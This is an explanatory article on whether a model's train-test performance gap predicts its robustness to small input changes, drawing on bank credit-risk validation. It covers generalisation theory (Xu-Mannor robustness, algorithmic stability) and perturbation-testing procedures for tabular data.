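# Does a larger gap between training and test performance predict poorer robustness in machine-learning models?

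## What are the train–test gap and robustness, and why would one predict the other?

A machine-learning model is a rule for making predictions that a computer has fitted to past examples. A lender, for instance, might fit a model to records of past borrowers, including whether they defaulted, and use it to estimate the probability that an applicant will default. Such models nearly always do better on the examples used to fit them than on new ones. This difference is the train–test gap, and a large one is the usual sign of overfitting, in which the model has fitted noise, meaning chance patterns in the training data that will not recur. Many people who build or check models expect an overfitted model to be fragile as well, so that slight changes to its inputs make its predictions inaccurate.

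Banks can face this question when they choose between models of default risk. A development team might bring two models to the bank's validators, the staff who independently check models before the bank uses them. One is a traditional statistical model that predicts about equally well for the borrowers in its training data and for new ones. The other is a machine-learning model that predicts better than the first for new borrowers, but better still for those in its training data. The validators have to decide whether that gap is a reason to distrust the machine-learning model. If they reject it, the bank gives up accuracy, so it will lend to more people who default or refuse more who would have repaid. If they accept it and it proves fragile, a rounding error in an applicant's reported income may determine whether the applicant gets a loan.

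American regulators leave this largely to judgement. The *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies issued to replace guidance from 2011, calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts with the independence and standing to bring about changes. It mentions tests on new samples and later time periods, but sets no enforceable standards. FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre, based its *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) on discussions with banks. It reports that validators check whether a model has overfitted and whether small changes in its input data produce very different outcomes. The second check takes more effort than subtracting test performance from training performance, so it would be convenient if the gap could predict its result.

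### Measuring the gap

Developers fit a model to training data and hold back test data until the end. They often also use a validation set to compare versions of the model and choose its settings, such as how many components it has and how complicated each may be. Because they pick the version that does best on the validation set, its score there tends to be slightly too high, which makes the gap between training and validation performance slightly too small.

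Measuring performance takes a metric. Some metrics are losses, which grow as predictions get worse. For numerical outcomes, such as the number of bicycles rented in an hour, the common choice is mean squared error (MSE), the average squared distance between the outcome $y_i$ and the prediction $\hat{y}_i$:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2$$

For yes-or-no outcomes, where $y_i$ is 1 for a default and 0 otherwise and the model gives a probability $p_i$, a common choice is log-loss:

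$$\text{log-loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[y_i\ln p_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right]$$

Log-loss penalizes confident errors most. If a model predicts a 60% chance that a borrower will default and the borrower repays, the penalty is 0.92. If the model had predicted 99%, the penalty would be 4.61.

The other standard metric for yes-or-no outcomes is AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. Random ranking gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so overstating everyone's risk by five percentage points would change the log-loss but not the AUC.

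Bhattacharyya, Vaughan and Nair (2022), in *Behavior of Hyper-Parameters for Selected Machine Learning Algorithms*, define the gap as the absolute difference between the training and validation values of whichever metric is in use. Their relative gap divides that difference by the validation value and expresses it as a percentage. With test data in place of validation data, the lender's two models might look like this (the figures are invented):

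| | Training | Test | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional model, AUC | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.01 | 1.3% |
| Machine-learning model, AUC | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.06 | 7.6% |
| Traditional model, log-loss | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 2.2% |
| Machine-learning model, log-loss | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 14.3% |

The machine-learning model performs better on test data by both metrics, but its gap is six times as large. Its absolute gap is the same for AUC and log-loss, but its relative gap is nearly twice as large for log-loss because the two metrics have different scales. A rule that rejects any model with a relative gap above 10% would therefore accept this one on AUC and reject it on log-loss. A small gap also doesn't make a model good. A model that gave every applicant the same probability would be useless, but it would have no gap because its AUC would be 0.5 on both training and test data.

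The gap also depends on where the test data come from. FinRegLab calls performance on data that are both outside the training sample and from a later period the gold standard for detecting overfitting. But borrowers and the economy change over time, so a gap measured this way reflects both overfitting and those changes. Randomly splitting data from a single period into training and test halves gives a cleaner measure of overfitting.

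### The models

Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe random forests, XGBoost and feedforward neural networks as the three most commonly used machine-learning algorithms for structured data, such as a table with one row per borrower and one column per variable. Lenders usually compare them with logistic regression, the traditional method.

Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and uses an S-shaped curve to convert the sum into a probability. It is a generalised linear model (GLM), a type of model that converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a prediction.

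A decision tree sorts borrowers into groups through a series of questions, such as whether card utilisation is above 60%, and gives everyone in a group the same prediction. A random forest grows many decision trees and averages their predictions. Each tree is trained on a random resample of the training data, with only a random subset of the inputs available at each split.

Gradient boosting also combines many trees, but it builds them in sequence. It fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones and scales down its contribution so that no single tree dominates. XGBoost is a popular implementation that adds penalties to limit overfitting.

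A feedforward neural network passes its input through layers of units, each of which takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a nonlinear function to it. Training adjusts all the weights together to reduce the loss.

Logistic regression is less flexible than trees and neural networks. FinRegLab gives the example of credit utilisation, where people who use a moderate share of their available credit may be safer than both those who hardly borrow and those who are close to their limits. A logistic regression with utilisation as a plain input can only predict that risk steadily rises or steadily falls as utilisation increases, unless a developer notices the dip in risk and builds it in by hand. Trees and neural networks can find the dip unaided, but they can also fit dips that appear in the data only by chance.

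### What "robust" can mean

Lending data routinely contains small input errors. In *How Data Quality Affects Machine Learning Models for Credit Risk Assessment*, Maurino (2025) corrupted an open-source credit dataset with missing values, noisy attributes, outliers and wrong labels to study the effect on ten widely used models. A perturbation test is a controlled version of the noisy-attribute case. The tester makes a small random change to each input, without refitting the model, and checks the model's output. The permitted size of the change is called the budget and is usually a share of each variable's standard deviation. If incomes have a standard deviation of $20,000, a budget of 5% means typical changes of about $1,000. The test assumes that these changes don't alter the correct answer, so that an error of $1,000 in a borrower's recorded income doesn't make the borrower more or less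 likely to default.

People then report at least three different things under the name of robustness.

Prediction volatility is how far a model's predictions move, whether or not they were correct to begin with. *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations* (Prakash R, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) uses it as the main measure, called ArPPV, which averages how far each borrower's prediction moves over many perturbations. The measure compares the new prediction with the old one rather than with the true outcome, because distance from the true outcome would mix instability with ordinary error. *Intervention Efficiency and Perturbation Validation Framework* (2025) takes a similar approach to choosing between clinical models built on small datasets. It adds random noise to the validation data only, repeats this many times, and favours the model with the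 most consistent predictions.

Perturbation drop is how much a model's performance falls between clean and perturbed test data. *Robustness*, a manual page for the open-access model-testing toolbox PiML, uses this definition and calls a model robust if its performance degrades only minimally.

Perturbed performance is how well the model performs on perturbed inputs. The same PiML test plots this level at each size of noise, so a reader can see both the level and the drop on one chart and may well not notice that they can lead to different conclusions about robustness.

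Suppose noise lowers the traditional model's AUC from 0.76 to 0.757 and the machine-learning model's from 0.79 to 0.775. The machine-learning model is less robust by perturbation drop, because it lost five times as much AUC. But it still performs better on the noisy data, so a validator could rate the traditional model as more robust but recommend the machine-learning model to a bank whose data are this noisy.

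Volatility and drop can also differ. If noise shifts many predictions substantially without changing how applicants rank, AUC hardly moves, yet applicants near the lender's cut-off get different decisions. Where thousands of borrowers have nearly identical scores, tiny shifts can change the ranking, and therefore AUC. Very low volatility isn't necessarily good, since a model that gives everyone the same probability has none. Prakash R and colleagues similarly note, in discussing budgets, that a model whose predictions stay the same even under large changes to important variables is flat and may have missed the pattern it was supposed to learn.

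Unlike the random changes discussed so far, an adversarial perturbation is a small change that someone has chosen to make the model err as badly as possible, so it is a much harsher test. Suppose a model adds up 100 independent inputs, each with weight 1, and noise moves each input by a typical amount $\delta$. Most of the movements cancel, and the total typically shifts by $\sqrt{100}\,\delta = 10\delta$. An adversary who can also move each input by $\delta$ pushes them all in the same direction and shifts the total by $100\delta$. The ratio between the two shifts grows with the number of inputs. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) reports that most of the tabular models in its comparison, which included XGBoost, had poor robustness to adversarial perturbations. This result is a reason to worry about applicants who game the system, but it is little evidence of how the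 models handle typing errors.

Distribution shift is a separate problem, in which the population on which the lender uses the model differs from the population in the training data. Prakash R and colleagues list three forms. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, as when a lender starts to attract younger applicants. In prior probability shift, the overall rate of the outcome changes, as when defaults become more common. In concept shift, the relation between inputs and outcome changes, so that an applicant with the same file is more likely to default than before. They doubt that any one model could be robust to all three, which seems right. A perturbation test changes each borrower's data slightly and assumes the right answer stays the same, but concept shift changes the right answer. PiML introduces its perturbation test with a warning about data drift, so readers could easily think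 the test covers both small perturbations and drift.

### Why a gap might go with fragility

The argument for a link concerns the model's prediction surface, which is a plot of its prediction for every possible combination of inputs. A model that fits noise has a jagged surface, so a small change in the inputs can change the prediction a lot.

Suppose two borrowers in the training data are alike except that one used 40% of her credit and repaid, while the other used 41% and defaulted. If the true probability of default was 0.2 for both, the difference in outcome was luck. A smooth model predicts about 0.2 for both. A model flexible enough to match the training data exactly might predict 0.01 at 40% and 0.99 at 41%, with a steep slope between.

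On these two training borrowers, the jagged model has a log-loss of 0.01, close to perfect. But new borrowers at the same two points default one time in five, and on them its average log-loss is about 2.3, against 0.5 for the smooth model. The jagged model's rise from 0.01 to 2.3 is its train–test gap. If a clerk records an applicant's utilisation of 40.5% half a point too high, the jagged model's prediction goes from around 0.5 to 0.99, while the smooth model's barely changes. The same slope produces both the large gap and the volatile prediction, so on this picture you can learn about one by measuring the other.

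Irrelevant inputs can also both widen the train–test gap and make a model less robust. Sudjianto and Zhang (2024), in *Model Validation Practice in Banking*, warn that such inputs introduce noise and lead to overfitting, and say that models with simple, meaningful inputs generalise better and are less sensitive to noise. If a model happens to give weight to a variable that has no bearing on default, it will do worse on new borrowers, and any error in recording that variable will change its predictions. *Black-box model risk in finance* (2021) describes this for neural networks with many inputs, where randomness in training can make some irrelevant inputs look important, especially when data are scarce.

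Cui, Sudjianto and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Robustness of Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees through One-Hot Encoding and Regularization*, state the link most directly: greater capacity brings a risk of overfitting, and the model becomes "highly sensitive to noise or random variations in the data". The earlier studies they cite for this are, by their own description, about adversarial examples in deep learning, so they do not establish much about random noise in a table of borrowers. "Noise in the data" can also mean either noise in the training data, which changes the fitted model, or noise in the inputs to a finished model, which changes a single prediction. Overfitting is by definition sensitivity to noise in the training data. It leads to sensitivity to input noise only if the fitted noise has left steep slopes where real applicants fall, and the train–test gap does not show where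 the slopes are because it is a difference between two averages.

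## Does a large gap imply fragility as a matter of logic?

No. A model can have a huge train–test gap and not react at all to small changes in its inputs, and another can have no gap and react badly. Some simple bookkeeping shows why. Let $L_{\text{train}}$, $L_{\text{test}}$ and $L_{\text{pert}}$ be a model's average loss on the training data, the clean test data and the perturbed test data. Then

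$$L_{\text{pert}} = L_{\text{train}} + (L_{\text{test}}-L_{\text{train}}) + (L_{\text{pert}}-L_{\text{test}})$$

The first bracket is the train–test gap and the second is the perturbation drop. The equation holds for any three numbers because the terms on the right cancel, so it doesn't relate the size of the gap to the size of the drop. The training loss and the gap determine the test loss, but the perturbed loss could still be almost anything.

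For AUC, where higher is better, the gap and the drop are instead subtracted from the training figure, so the model in the previous section's invented example ends with an AUC of 0.85 − 0.06 − 0.015 = 0.775. The equation doesn't include prediction volatility.

### Two counterexamples

Suppose a lender's model is a lookup table. If an applicant's record matches a training record in every variable, the model returns that borrower's outcome, 1 for a default and 0 otherwise. If nothing matches, it returns 0.2, the overall default rate. Suppose also that the records are so detailed that no two borrowers match exactly.

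On the training data, the table has an AUC of 1 and a mean squared error of 0. On test data, it returns 0.2 for everyone, so its AUC is 0.5 and its mean squared error is $0.2 \times 0.8^2 + 0.8 \times 0.2^2 = 0.16$. An AUC gap of 0.5 is the largest possible unless a model ranks new borrowers worse than chance. But test records with added noise still match nothing in the table, so the model still returns 0.2, and its prediction volatility and perturbation drop are both zero.

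A useful model can also have a large gap without being less robust than a model with a small one. If the table returns the traditional model's prediction, rather than 0.2, whenever nothing matches, the combined model has a training AUC of 1 and a test AUC of 0.76. Its gap is 0.24, compared with 0.01 for the traditional model alone. A validator who went by the gap would reject the combined model and accept the traditional one, although both would give every new applicant the same prediction. This example is artificial, but some real models also match their training data exactly and still predict well, a phenomenon studied as benign overfitting.

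In the opposite case, a manager decides before seeing any data to reject every applicant whose income is below 30,000. The training data did not influence this rule, so they are just another random sample from the population, and the expected gap is zero. The error rates on the two samples will still differ a little by chance. If the rule is wrong for 20% of borrowers and each sample has 10,000 records, the rates will typically be about half a percentage point apart.

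Yet if a clerk records an income near the line slightly wrongly, the decision can flip. The overall effect depends on how many applicants are near the line. If incomes follow a bell curve around 50,000 with a standard deviation of 20,000, errors of about 1,000 flip the decision for only 1% of applicants. But suppose the lender serves a factory town where temporary staff earn 29,800 and usually default, while permanent staff earn 30,200 and usually repay, so that the rule is right 80% of the time. The same errors now flip 42% of decisions and reduce accuracy to 55%, a perturbation drop of 25 percentage points, while the expected gap is still zero.

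Despite these examples, it could still be true that among the models people actually train, those with larger gaps tend to be more fragile. This weaker claim is probably what most people have in mind, and a well-known theorem seems to support it.

### The Xu–Mannor theorem

Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, proved that a learning algorithm that is robust in a particular sense must have a small gap. Their definition starts by dividing all possible borrowers into $K$ cells. A "borrower" here means the inputs and the outcome together, so one cell might contain everyone who earns between 30,000 and 40,000 and defaults. The choice of cells must not depend on the training data.

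Write $A_S$ for the model that the algorithm produces from a training set $S$, and $\ell(A_S, z)$ for that model's loss on a borrower $z$. The algorithm is $(K, \varepsilon)$-robust if, for every training borrower $s$ and every possible borrower $z$ in the same cell,

$$|\ell(A_S, s) - \ell(A_S, z)| \le \varepsilon$$

So the loss on a new borrower is never more than $\varepsilon$ away from the loss on a training borrower in the same cell. Now suppose the $n$ training records are independent draws from the population and the loss always lies between 0 and $M$. Xu and Mannor show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

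$$|\text{expected loss} - \text{training loss}| \le \varepsilon + M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2 + 2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

The left side is the size of the train–test gap, with the population average used in place of the test-sample average.

The proof separates two sources of the gap. Within a cell, the model may do worse on new borrowers than on training borrowers, but by definition the difference is at most $\varepsilon$. The training sample may also contain the cells in the wrong proportions. If a cell contains 10% of the population but only 7% of the training records, and the model does badly there, the training loss will be too low. The square-root term bounds this second error and comes from a standard inequality for how far sample proportions stray from true ones. The term grows with the number of cells, because there are more proportions to get wrong, and shrinks as the sample grows.

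The theorem covers only some of the usual metrics. Squared error between a probability and a yes-or-no outcome lies between 0 and 1, so $M = 1$. Log-loss has no upper limit, so a lender would first have to restrict the predictions to a range. A range of 1% to 99% gives $M = 4.61$. The theorem as stated doesn't apply to AUC, which is defined on pairs of borrowers.

With $M = 1$, 100 cells, 10,000 training records and $\delta = 0.05$, the square-root term is

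$$\sqrt{\frac{2(100)(0.693) + 2(2.996)}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.12$$

If $\varepsilon$ were 0.05, the gap would be at most 0.17 with 95% probability. That is a loose limit, but it does say something.

A realistic dataset can need far more than 100 cells. A credit dataset might have 23 variables, and splitting each one in two at its median gives $2^{23}$ cells, or about 8.4 million, even before separating defaulters from non-defaulters. The square-root term then rises to about 34, although a squared-error gap can't exceed 1. Getting it back down to 0.12 would take about 800 million training records. These cells are still coarse, since a single cell can span incomes from the median to the highest in the dataset. *Supervised Metric Learning with Generalization Guarantees* (2013) points out that finer cells can make $\varepsilon$ as small as you like, but only by raising $K$. With 23 variables,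 $K$ is already too large for the bound to be useful while $\varepsilon$ is still large.

### Reading the theorem backwards

The theorem runs from robustness to a small gap. The claim about overfitted models runs from a large gap to fragility, so it looks like the contrapositive, which is true whenever the theorem is. Rearranging the inequality gives

$$\varepsilon \ge \text{gap} - M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2 + 2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

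A large gap therefore means that either $\varepsilon$ is large or there are too many cells for the amount of data. The lookup table has a squared-error gap of 0.16, so with 100 cells and 10,000 records, $\varepsilon$ must be at least 0.04. A more ordinary gap of 0.02 would put no lower limit on $\varepsilon$, because it is smaller than the square-root term. Even with only 100 cells, the lender would need more than 360,000 records for a gap of 0.02 to set one.

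Even if the lender has enough data and $\varepsilon$ is definitely large, this isn't the fragility that perturbation tests usually measure. The definition of $\varepsilon$ compares training borrowers with their neighbours, whereas perturbation tests usually start from test borrowers and move them. With the lookup table, a training borrower who defaulted has a squared error of 0 and a new defaulter in the same cell has one of 0.64, so $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.64. Moving a training record slightly changes the prediction from 0 or 1 to 0.2, but doing the same to a test record doesn't change its prediction. The steep places required by the contrapositive exist, but only at points where no new applicant will ever be.

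The theorem also uses the largest difference in loss anywhere, so one odd training borrower is enough to make $\varepsilon$ large, while a perturbation test normally averages over many borrowers. The theorem can also compare borrowers who are much further apart. If the cells split income at the median, two borrowers in the same cell may have incomes tens of thousands apart, while a typical perturbation would move income by only about 1,000. A model that gives those two borrowers different predictions may be right to do so.

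A small $\varepsilon$ doesn't guarantee stable predictions either. Suppose we score the income rule 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, and divide borrowers into four cells by whether their income is above or below 30,000 and whether they defaulted. Everyone in a cell gets the same decision and has the same outcome, so the loss is constant and $\varepsilon = 0$. Xu and Mannor's definition compares borrowers only within a cell, so the rule counts as perfectly robust even though it failed badly in the factory town. They also show that an algorithm is $(2K, 0)$-robust if it divides the inputs into $K$ regions and labels each by a majority vote of its training records. A small change in someone's inputs can still change the prediction by moving them into another region.

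### "Weak robustness"

Xu and Mannor also prove a result that is easy to misread. They write in their abstract that "a weak notion of robustness is both sufficient and necessary for generalizability". If a model could generalise only by being robust, a large gap would be a sign of fragility.

Their weak notion of robustness, however, is very nearly the same condition as generalisation and has little to do with small input changes. As the training set grows, the lender also draws a fresh sample of the same size each time. The algorithm is weakly robust if there is a collection of possible fresh samples, with total probability tending to 1, in which even the highest average loss ends up no higher than the training loss. They say an algorithm generalises if its expected loss on new data ends up no higher than its training loss. The proof that links the two relies mainly on the fact that the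 average loss over a large fresh sample is almost certain to be close to the expected loss.

The equivalence is correct, but it concerns average losses on whole samples and doesn't limit how far one applicant's prediction may move when one input changes. By this standard, the income rule is weakly robust because it does equally well on old and new data, while the lookup table is not because its gap stays at 0.16 however many records the lender adds. A perturbation test would rank the lookup table as more robust than the income rule.

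### Changing the training data instead

A different kind of sensitivity, called algorithmic stability, does match the gap exactly. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, studied how a model changes when someone removes or replaces a single training record and fits the model again. The applicant's data stay the same, unlike in a perturbation test, which changes them and keeps the model fixed.

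Take a training set $S$ and a borrower $z'$ who is not in it. Let $S'$ be the same set with one record swapped for $z'$. For any algorithm that ignores the order of its training records, Bousquet and Elisseeff show that

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{expected loss} - \text{training loss}] = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(A_S, z') - \ell(A_{S'}, z')\right]$$

The average gap exactly equals the average amount by which a borrower's loss falls when that borrower is added to the training data. For the lookup table, adding a borrower lowers the average loss from 0.16 to 0, so the gap is 0.16. For the income rule, adding a borrower doesn't change the average loss, so the gap is zero.

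I think the gap is best understood as measuring how much the model has adapted to the particular people it was trained on. It doesn't measure whether the model's prediction for someone would change after a typing error in their data.

Bousquet and Elisseeff define several versions of algorithmic stability, and whether the lookup table is stable depends on which one is used. "Hypothesis stability" is the average change in loss on a new borrower after removing one training record, and "pointwise hypothesis stability" is the average change on the removed borrower. Removing a record from the table changes no new borrower's prediction, so the table is perfectly stable by the first measure but very unstable by the second. The strictest version, "uniform stability", takes the largest possible change over all training sets, removed records and borrowers, and the table is unstable by that measure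 too.

Algorithmic stability also differs from Xu and Mannor's robustness. In *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022) stress that an algorithm can have either without the other. Their example is lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets many weights to zero, which can be robust without being stable. If two input variables carry almost the same information, changing one training record can make lasso switch from using one to using the other.

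### Later versions of the bound

Kawaguchi and colleagues mainly wanted to reduce the cost of having many cells. An earlier result had shown that the $\sqrt{K}$ in Xu and Mannor's theorem is unavoidable for the worst possible population. Kawaguchi and colleagues got round this by counting the cells that contain at least one training record. If there are $T$ of these, the square-root term becomes

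$$M\left[(\sqrt2+1)\sqrt{\frac{T\ln(2K/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{2T\ln(2K/\delta)}{n}\right]$$

They also define $M$ as the largest loss of the fitted model, whereas Xu and Mannor needed the largest loss of any model the algorithm might have produced.

The total number of cells, $K$, now matters only through its logarithm. This is a big improvement when $K$ is enormous and the data are concentrated in a few cells, but otherwise the new term can be larger than the old one. In the example with 100 cells and 10,000 records, if every cell contains someone, the term rises from 0.12 to 0.86. For the 23-variable table it falls from 34, but it drops below 1 only if all 10,000 borrowers fit into 54 or fewer of the 8.4 million cells, and real borrowers are surely more varied than that. Kawaguchi and colleagues tested the idea on image datasets and found that, after they reduced each image to three numbers,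 the training images filled fewer than 30 of 100 cells. Even with 30 filled cells and 60,000 images, though, the new term would be about 0.16, compared with 0.05 for the old one.

Than, Phan and Vu (2024) address the other term, $\varepsilon$, in *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization*. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, a single mistake can raise $\varepsilon$ to 1 when the model is right about anyone else in the same cell. They argue that this happens even to the best possible classifier when the classes overlap, as defaulters and non-defaulters do. Cells that follow the classifier's own borders would avoid the problem, as the majority-vote example shows, but normally nobody can draw them in advance.

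Their solution is to replace the single worst difference with averages. They computed the bounds for 20 neural networks that classify images from ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs. The networks' actual error rates were between 16% and 30%. The earlier bound, in Kawaguchi and colleagues' form, was between 134% and 153%, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Taking the worst difference in each cell and averaging across cells barely helped. Averaging inside the cells as well lowered the bound to between 55% and 92%. They estimated these averages from 50,000 held-out images with known labels, which could be used to measure the error rate directly.

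Their figures also show why a valid bound can be a poor guide to which model is more fragile. ResNet-18 has a gap of about 9 percentage points and an average difference in loss within cells of about 0.39. The newer version of ResNet-152, a much larger network, has a bigger gap, about 12.5 points, but a smaller average difference, about 0.21. Both satisfy the inequality easily because it sets only an upper limit on the gap, and that limit is high. Across all 20 networks, the correlation between the gap and the average difference is close to zero. Although these differences are between separate photographs in the same cell and don't measure the effect of perturbations, they are the quantity that the theory connects to the gap.

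Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, extend the same approach to new data from a different population.

### Does fitting noise force a model to be steep?

The original intuition was about slopes: a model that fits noise must have a jagged surface. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, prove something close to the opposite for smooth models. They assume that a model's slope is never steeper than $L$, so that moving the inputs by a distance $\rho$ moves the prediction by at most $L\rho$. They write $\sigma^2$ for the noise in the outcomes, meaning the mean squared error that would remain even if the model knew every borrower's true probability of default. An adversary may move each borrower's inputs by up to $\rho$. Then

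$$\text{perturbed test loss} - \text{perturbed training loss} \ge \sigma^2 - \left(\sqrt{\text{training loss}} + L\rho\right)^2$$

where the perturbed test loss is an average over the whole population.

Suppose every borrower has a 20% chance of defaulting, so $\sigma^2 = 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$. A model with a training loss of 0.09 must have fitted noise, since no model can expect to get below 0.16 on new borrowers. Suppose also that the adversary can't move any prediction by more than 0.05. The perturbed training loss is then at most $(0.3 + 0.05)^2 = 0.1225$, and the perturbed test loss is at least 0.16, so a gap of at least 0.0375 remains. This model is overfitted, yet an adversary can hardly move its predictions. If its predictions changed sharply between nearby inputs, perturbing the training inputs would raise its training loss and could close the gap.

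A model can overfit this smoothly as long as training borrowers with different outcomes are far enough apart to leave room for gentle slopes between them. These borrowers get closer together as the dataset grows. Wu and colleagues show that if a model fits noisy data almost perfectly, its steepest slope must grow at least in proportion to $n^{1/d}$, where $n$ is the number of training records and $d$ is the number of inputs. The paper by More and colleagues builds on this result.

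This links overfitting to steepness, but the link weakens quickly as inputs are added. With one input, such as card utilisation, a hundred times as many borrowers would raise the minimum slope a hundredfold. With 23 inputs, the minimum slope would rise by only about 22% (a factor of $100^{1/23}$). The earlier example of a sharp change in the prediction between borrowers at 40% and 41% utilisation assumed that they were alike in every other respect. In a table with 23 variables, few borrowers have a neighbour that close. Real models may be much steeper than the minimum, but finding out requires a perturbation test.

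## How is stability under small input changes measured on tabular data?

Prakash R and colleagues, who worked in model risk management at the bank Wells Fargo, give a detailed procedure for measuring prediction volatility.

For each borrower $i$, the tester makes $K$ slightly altered copies of the record and runs the finished model on all of them. If $\hat{y}_i$ is the original prediction and $\hat{y}_{ik}$ is the prediction for copy $k$, the borrower's root perturbed prediction volatility is

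$$\text{rPPV}_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\hat{y}_{ik}-\hat{y}_i)^2}$$

Squaring the changes stops rises and falls from cancelling out, and the square root puts the result back on the scale of the predictions. ArPPV is the average over all $n$ borrowers:

$$\text{ArPPV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{rPPV}_i$$

Suppose a model predicts a 0.20 probability of default for one borrower, and 0.22, 0.19, 0.20 and 0.25 for four altered copies of that borrower's record. The changes are 0.02, −0.01, 0 and 0.05, so the rPPV is $\sqrt{0.0030/4} = 0.027$. For a second borrower, the model predicts 0.60 for the original record and 0.60, 0.61, 0.59 and 0.60 for the copies, so the rPPV is 0.007. The ArPPV for these two borrowers is 0.017. Prakash R and colleagues made 100 copies of each record in their tests.

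The calculation doesn't use the borrowers' outcomes, so a lender can run it on people whose loans are still open. Measuring from the true outcome would give different results. If the first borrower repaid and the second defaulted, the root mean square distances would be 0.22 and 0.40. The second borrower would look less stable even though their prediction hardly moved, because nearly all of the 0.40 was there before anyone added noise.

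A tester who cares more about bad cases can use each borrower's largest change instead of the root mean square. In the example, the largest changes are 0.05 and 0.01, which average 0.03. The largest change grows with the number of copies, so two maxima are comparable only if the testers made the same number of copies. If a prediction responds linearly to normally distributed noise, the largest of 10 changes averages about 1.9 times the typical change, and the largest of 100 averages about 2.7 times.

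### Adding noise to numeric variables

The simplest version, which Prakash R and colleagues call raw perturbation, changes variable $j$ by

$$\Delta x_j = b\,\sigma_j\,\epsilon_j$$

where $b$ is the budget, $\sigma_j$ is the variable's standard deviation and $\epsilon_j$ is a random draw from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. For the first section's incomes, with a standard deviation of $20,000, a 5% budget keeps 99.7% of changes below $3,000. Values that would leave the variable's observed range go back to its minimum or maximum.

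The noise can be drawn independently for each variable, or it can copy the correlations in the data. If two monthly bills usually rise together, correlated noise usually raises or lowers both. The choice can matter a lot when variables are nearly duplicates. Suppose two bills have a correlation of 0.95 and the noise typically moves each by $\delta$. If a model adds them, the total typically shifts by $1.41\delta$ under independent noise and $1.97\delta$ under correlated noise. If it subtracts one from the other, the difference typically shifts by $1.41\delta$ under independent noise but only $0.32\delta$ under correlated noise. Linear models that overfit often put large weights of opposite sign on near-duplicate inputs, and correlated noise would largely hide the resulting instability.

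Prakash R and colleagues prefer correlated noise because it keeps the altered records realistic, though they expect little difference at small budgets unless the inputs are highly correlated. I think the better choice depends on the purpose of the test. Correlated noise turns a borrower into a similar, plausible one, while independent noise is closer to a clerk's typing error, which changes one bill but not the next.

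Raw perturbation also treats a $1,000 change as equally small everywhere, even though it might take a borrower past thousands of others in a crowded part of the income range and past nobody at the top. Adaptive perturbation shrinks the noise where data are dense. The tester sorts each variable into bins with equal numbers of borrowers, measures the standard deviation within each bin and smooths the results across neighbouring bins. If $s_q$ is the smoothed figure for bin $q$, borrowers in that bin get noise on the scale

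$$\tilde{\sigma}_{q} = \frac{s_q}{\min(\max s,\ \sigma_j)}\,\sigma_j$$

in place of $\sigma_j$, where $\max s$ is the figure for the most spread-out bin. Suppose $s_q$ is $600 in a crowded bin around $30,000 and $15,000 in the sparsest bin. The noise scale in the crowded bin is then $800, and a 5% budget gives typical changes of $40. In the sparsest bin they are still $1,000.

This can reverse the conclusion about a model. If this lender's borrowers include the factory workers from the previous section, whose incomes are $200 above or below the cut-off, raw noise flips 42% of their decisions and adaptive noise flips almost none. Adaptive noise is reasonable for checking whether a model treats similar people similarly. But a clerk's typing errors don't get smaller because many people earn about the same, so raw noise is more relevant for recording errors.

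*Towards a framework on tabular synthetic data generation* (Shen, Sudjianto and colleagues, 2024) describes a related method called quantile perturbation. The tester converts each value to its rank in the data, adds noise to the rank and converts the result back. With a 5% budget, a value can move up or down by as much as five percentile points. If incomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $20,000, a five-point move changes a middle income by about $2,500, but a move from the 90th to the 95th percentile adds about $7,300. A 5% budget therefore means different amounts of noise under different methods, as Shen and colleagues warn.

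Whole-number variables need rounding after noise is added. A decision tree that separates borrowers with one missed payment from those with two could split at 1.1 or 1.9 without affecting any real borrower, but the result for a copy with 1.5 missed payments would depend on this arbitrary choice. However, rounding removes any change smaller than 0.5. If the number of missed payments has a standard deviation of 1, a 5% budget will practically never change it, and a 50% budget will change it in about a third of copies. Prakash R and colleagues therefore increased the noise for such variables by hand. That seems unavoidable, but it means that the stated budget doesn't describe the noise on these variables, which are often among the most important in lending.

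### Changing categories

Categorical features such as education or marital status are hard to change by a small amount. One option is to replace the value with one drawn at random from the whole dataset, but this doesn't account for which values are similar and can create impossible records, such as a Sunday that is also a working day.

Prakash R and colleagues instead define a "pseudo-distance" between two categories as the difference in their average outcomes, scaled so that the two most different categories are 1 apart. In a dataset of Taiwanese credit-card customers, the default rate was 23.5% for people whose highest level of education was university, 25.6% for high school, 19.7% for graduate school and 7.7% for "others". University is therefore 0.12 from high school, 0.21 from graduate school and 0.88 from "others".

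The tester adds up the distances over all the categorical variables. With $p$ such variables and a budget $b$, an altered record may be at most $bp$ away from the original, and its combination of categories must occur in the training data. The tester draws at random from the qualifying combinations, then keeps each draw with a fixed acceptance probability and otherwise restores the original. This last step is mainly for variables with two categories, where the distance between the categories is always 1. If such a variable is the only one in the test, it never changes below a budget of 100%, and at 100% every draw would change it if there were no acceptance step. An acceptance probability of 0.5 leaves about half the copies unchanged.

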